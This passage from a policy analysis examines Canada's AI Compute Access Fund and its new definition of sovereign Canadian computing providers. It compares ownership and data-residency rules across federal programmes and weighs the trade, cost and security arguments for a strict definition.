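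The remaining $880 million or so could support $1.1 billion in computing bills at the 80 percent rate. *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the programme runs until the end of March 2030. If computing costs $10 million per megawatt a year, as in the earlier backstop example, the fund could support an average of about 33 megawatts over that period. That would fill one or two medium-sized sites, which is useful business for a young Canadian provider but only about a fifteenth of the 500 megawatts.

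Applicants must have fewer than 500 employees, an agreement with a provider, and either revenue or a first large round of venture capital. Eligible projects cost between $100,000 and $5 million.

The first phase was slow. ISED aimed to decide within 90 business days of the July 2025 deadline, or by mid-December, but announced the first awards in May 2026. The first call under the new rules is for health and life sciences companies, which have until 17 December 2026 to submit a statement of interest. Those that ISED invites to continue must apply by 4 January 2027.

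### How the definition compares with earlier ones

To qualify for the 80 percent rate, a provider must be incorporated in Canada and have "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority". It must also operate its computing infrastructure in Canada, and process and store the data there. These conditions cover location, ownership and some aspects of operations, but not foreign law or the supply of chips and software.

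| Programme | Who may own or control the computing | Where the data must be | Dependence on foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Fund, 2025 (higher rate) | Any company with a Canadian entity | Canada | No rule |
| Call for data centres, January 2026 | "Sovereignty factors", not defined in the public call | Not specified in the public call | Preference for Canadian partners and supply chains |
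| Supercomputer programme, April 2026 | Canadian entities, by ownership or contract | Applicants must "prioritize" Canada | Plans to use Canadian technology and limit lock-in |
| Access Fund, November 2026 (80 percent rate) | Canadian owners with decision-making authority | Canada | No rule |

The new definition is stricter than the supercomputer programme's on ownership and data. Torys' *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026) explains that Canadians can control the supercomputer by contract without owning it, and that applicants need only prioritize keeping data in the country. But the supercomputer rules better address the risk of a sudden restriction like the one in June. They ask applicants to guard against a foreign party unilaterally cutting off or limiting access, and the Access Fund's published criteria include nothing as direct.

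The call for data centres of more than 100 megawatts gave developers the least guidance on sovereignty. ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* (2026) listed "sovereignty factors" between Indigenous participation and energy considerations but did not explain them. The intake form that developers requested by email may have included more detail. The omission matters because these projects resemble the 500-megawatt plan much more closely than the Access Fund does.

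The new wording does not define "ultimate" ownership, which could mean more than half of the shares, control of the votes or, as in telecoms, a higher threshold. A provider might also be Canadian-owned but lease its chips or its building from an American company. Geist notes that the standards for decision-making authority are undefined too. ISED could borrow the telecom rules, which lawyers and regulators have used for decades, but it would have to adapt them for young companies that depend on foreign venture capital.

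A spokesperson for ISED told McIntyre that the definition applies strictly to the fund's new subsidy. The government can therefore still choose a different definition for the 500 megawatts. The spokesperson added that "the principle is consistent" and that Canada must keep control of the capabilities critical to its national interests.

### How strict the definition should be

Kervin (2026) reports in *Who gets to count as ‘Canadian’ in tech procurement?* that, just before the budget, the Canadian Shield Institute proposed a tighter test of which businesses count as Canadian. Vass Bednar, the institute's managing director, called the new rules "the clearest definition we've seen", and the institute wants Ottawa to apply similar criteria to federal contracts in general. It argues that public money meant to build a Canadian industry should not end up with foreign companies. Subsidised customers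 can also help a Canadian provider borrow for its next data centre.

This argument is stronger on control than on money. Much of the money spent on an AI data centre goes to foreign chip makers, whoever owns the site. Canadian ownership keeps the operator's profit and the most important decisions in Canada, and those may be worth paying for.

Critics of a strict definition can object on grounds of price, speed and capacity. The large American companies buy chips in bulk and already have data centres and trained staff in Canada. A startup that needs chips in January gains little from a Canadian provider that will be better in 2029. If few providers qualify for federal guarantees, those few will face less competition. These are good reasons for the Access Fund to keep covering part of the cost of American-owned computing, as it does at the 50 percent rate.

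They are weaker reasons to give American companies guarantees under the 500-megawatt plan. Most of that capacity doesn't exist yet, so withholding them would not take away computing that anyone uses today. Bell's plan for 1,200 megawatts also suggests that a Canadian company can propose large enough sites, although Bell still has to finance and build most of that capacity. Amazon and Microsoft can borrow cheaply without federal help, so if the guarantees are meant to fix a financing problem, they should go to companies that have trouble raising money.

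Trade law leaves Canada some room to subsidise computing on condition that the servers stay in the country. CUSMA, the North American trade agreement that took effect in 2020, stops Canada from making that a condition of doing business there, but a company that turns down a subsidy can still do business. The agreement's chapters on services and investment also exempt subsidies from their main rules on equal treatment. The political risk is harder to judge. The US government could object to even a legal programme if it favours Canadian providers, and Canada has backed down on digital policy before.

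A strict legal test that barred sovereign providers from doing business in the United States might exclude both Bell and TELUS, the companies most able to build large sites in Canada. Losing them would hurt most customers more than it protected them. A firm that trains a model to find faults in welds, for example, has little to fear from an American warrant. The risk is more serious for patient records, and health companies are the first to apply under the new definition. ISED could address this without changing which providers qualify by requiring projects that use patient data to keep their own encryption keys and use chips that protect data during processing.
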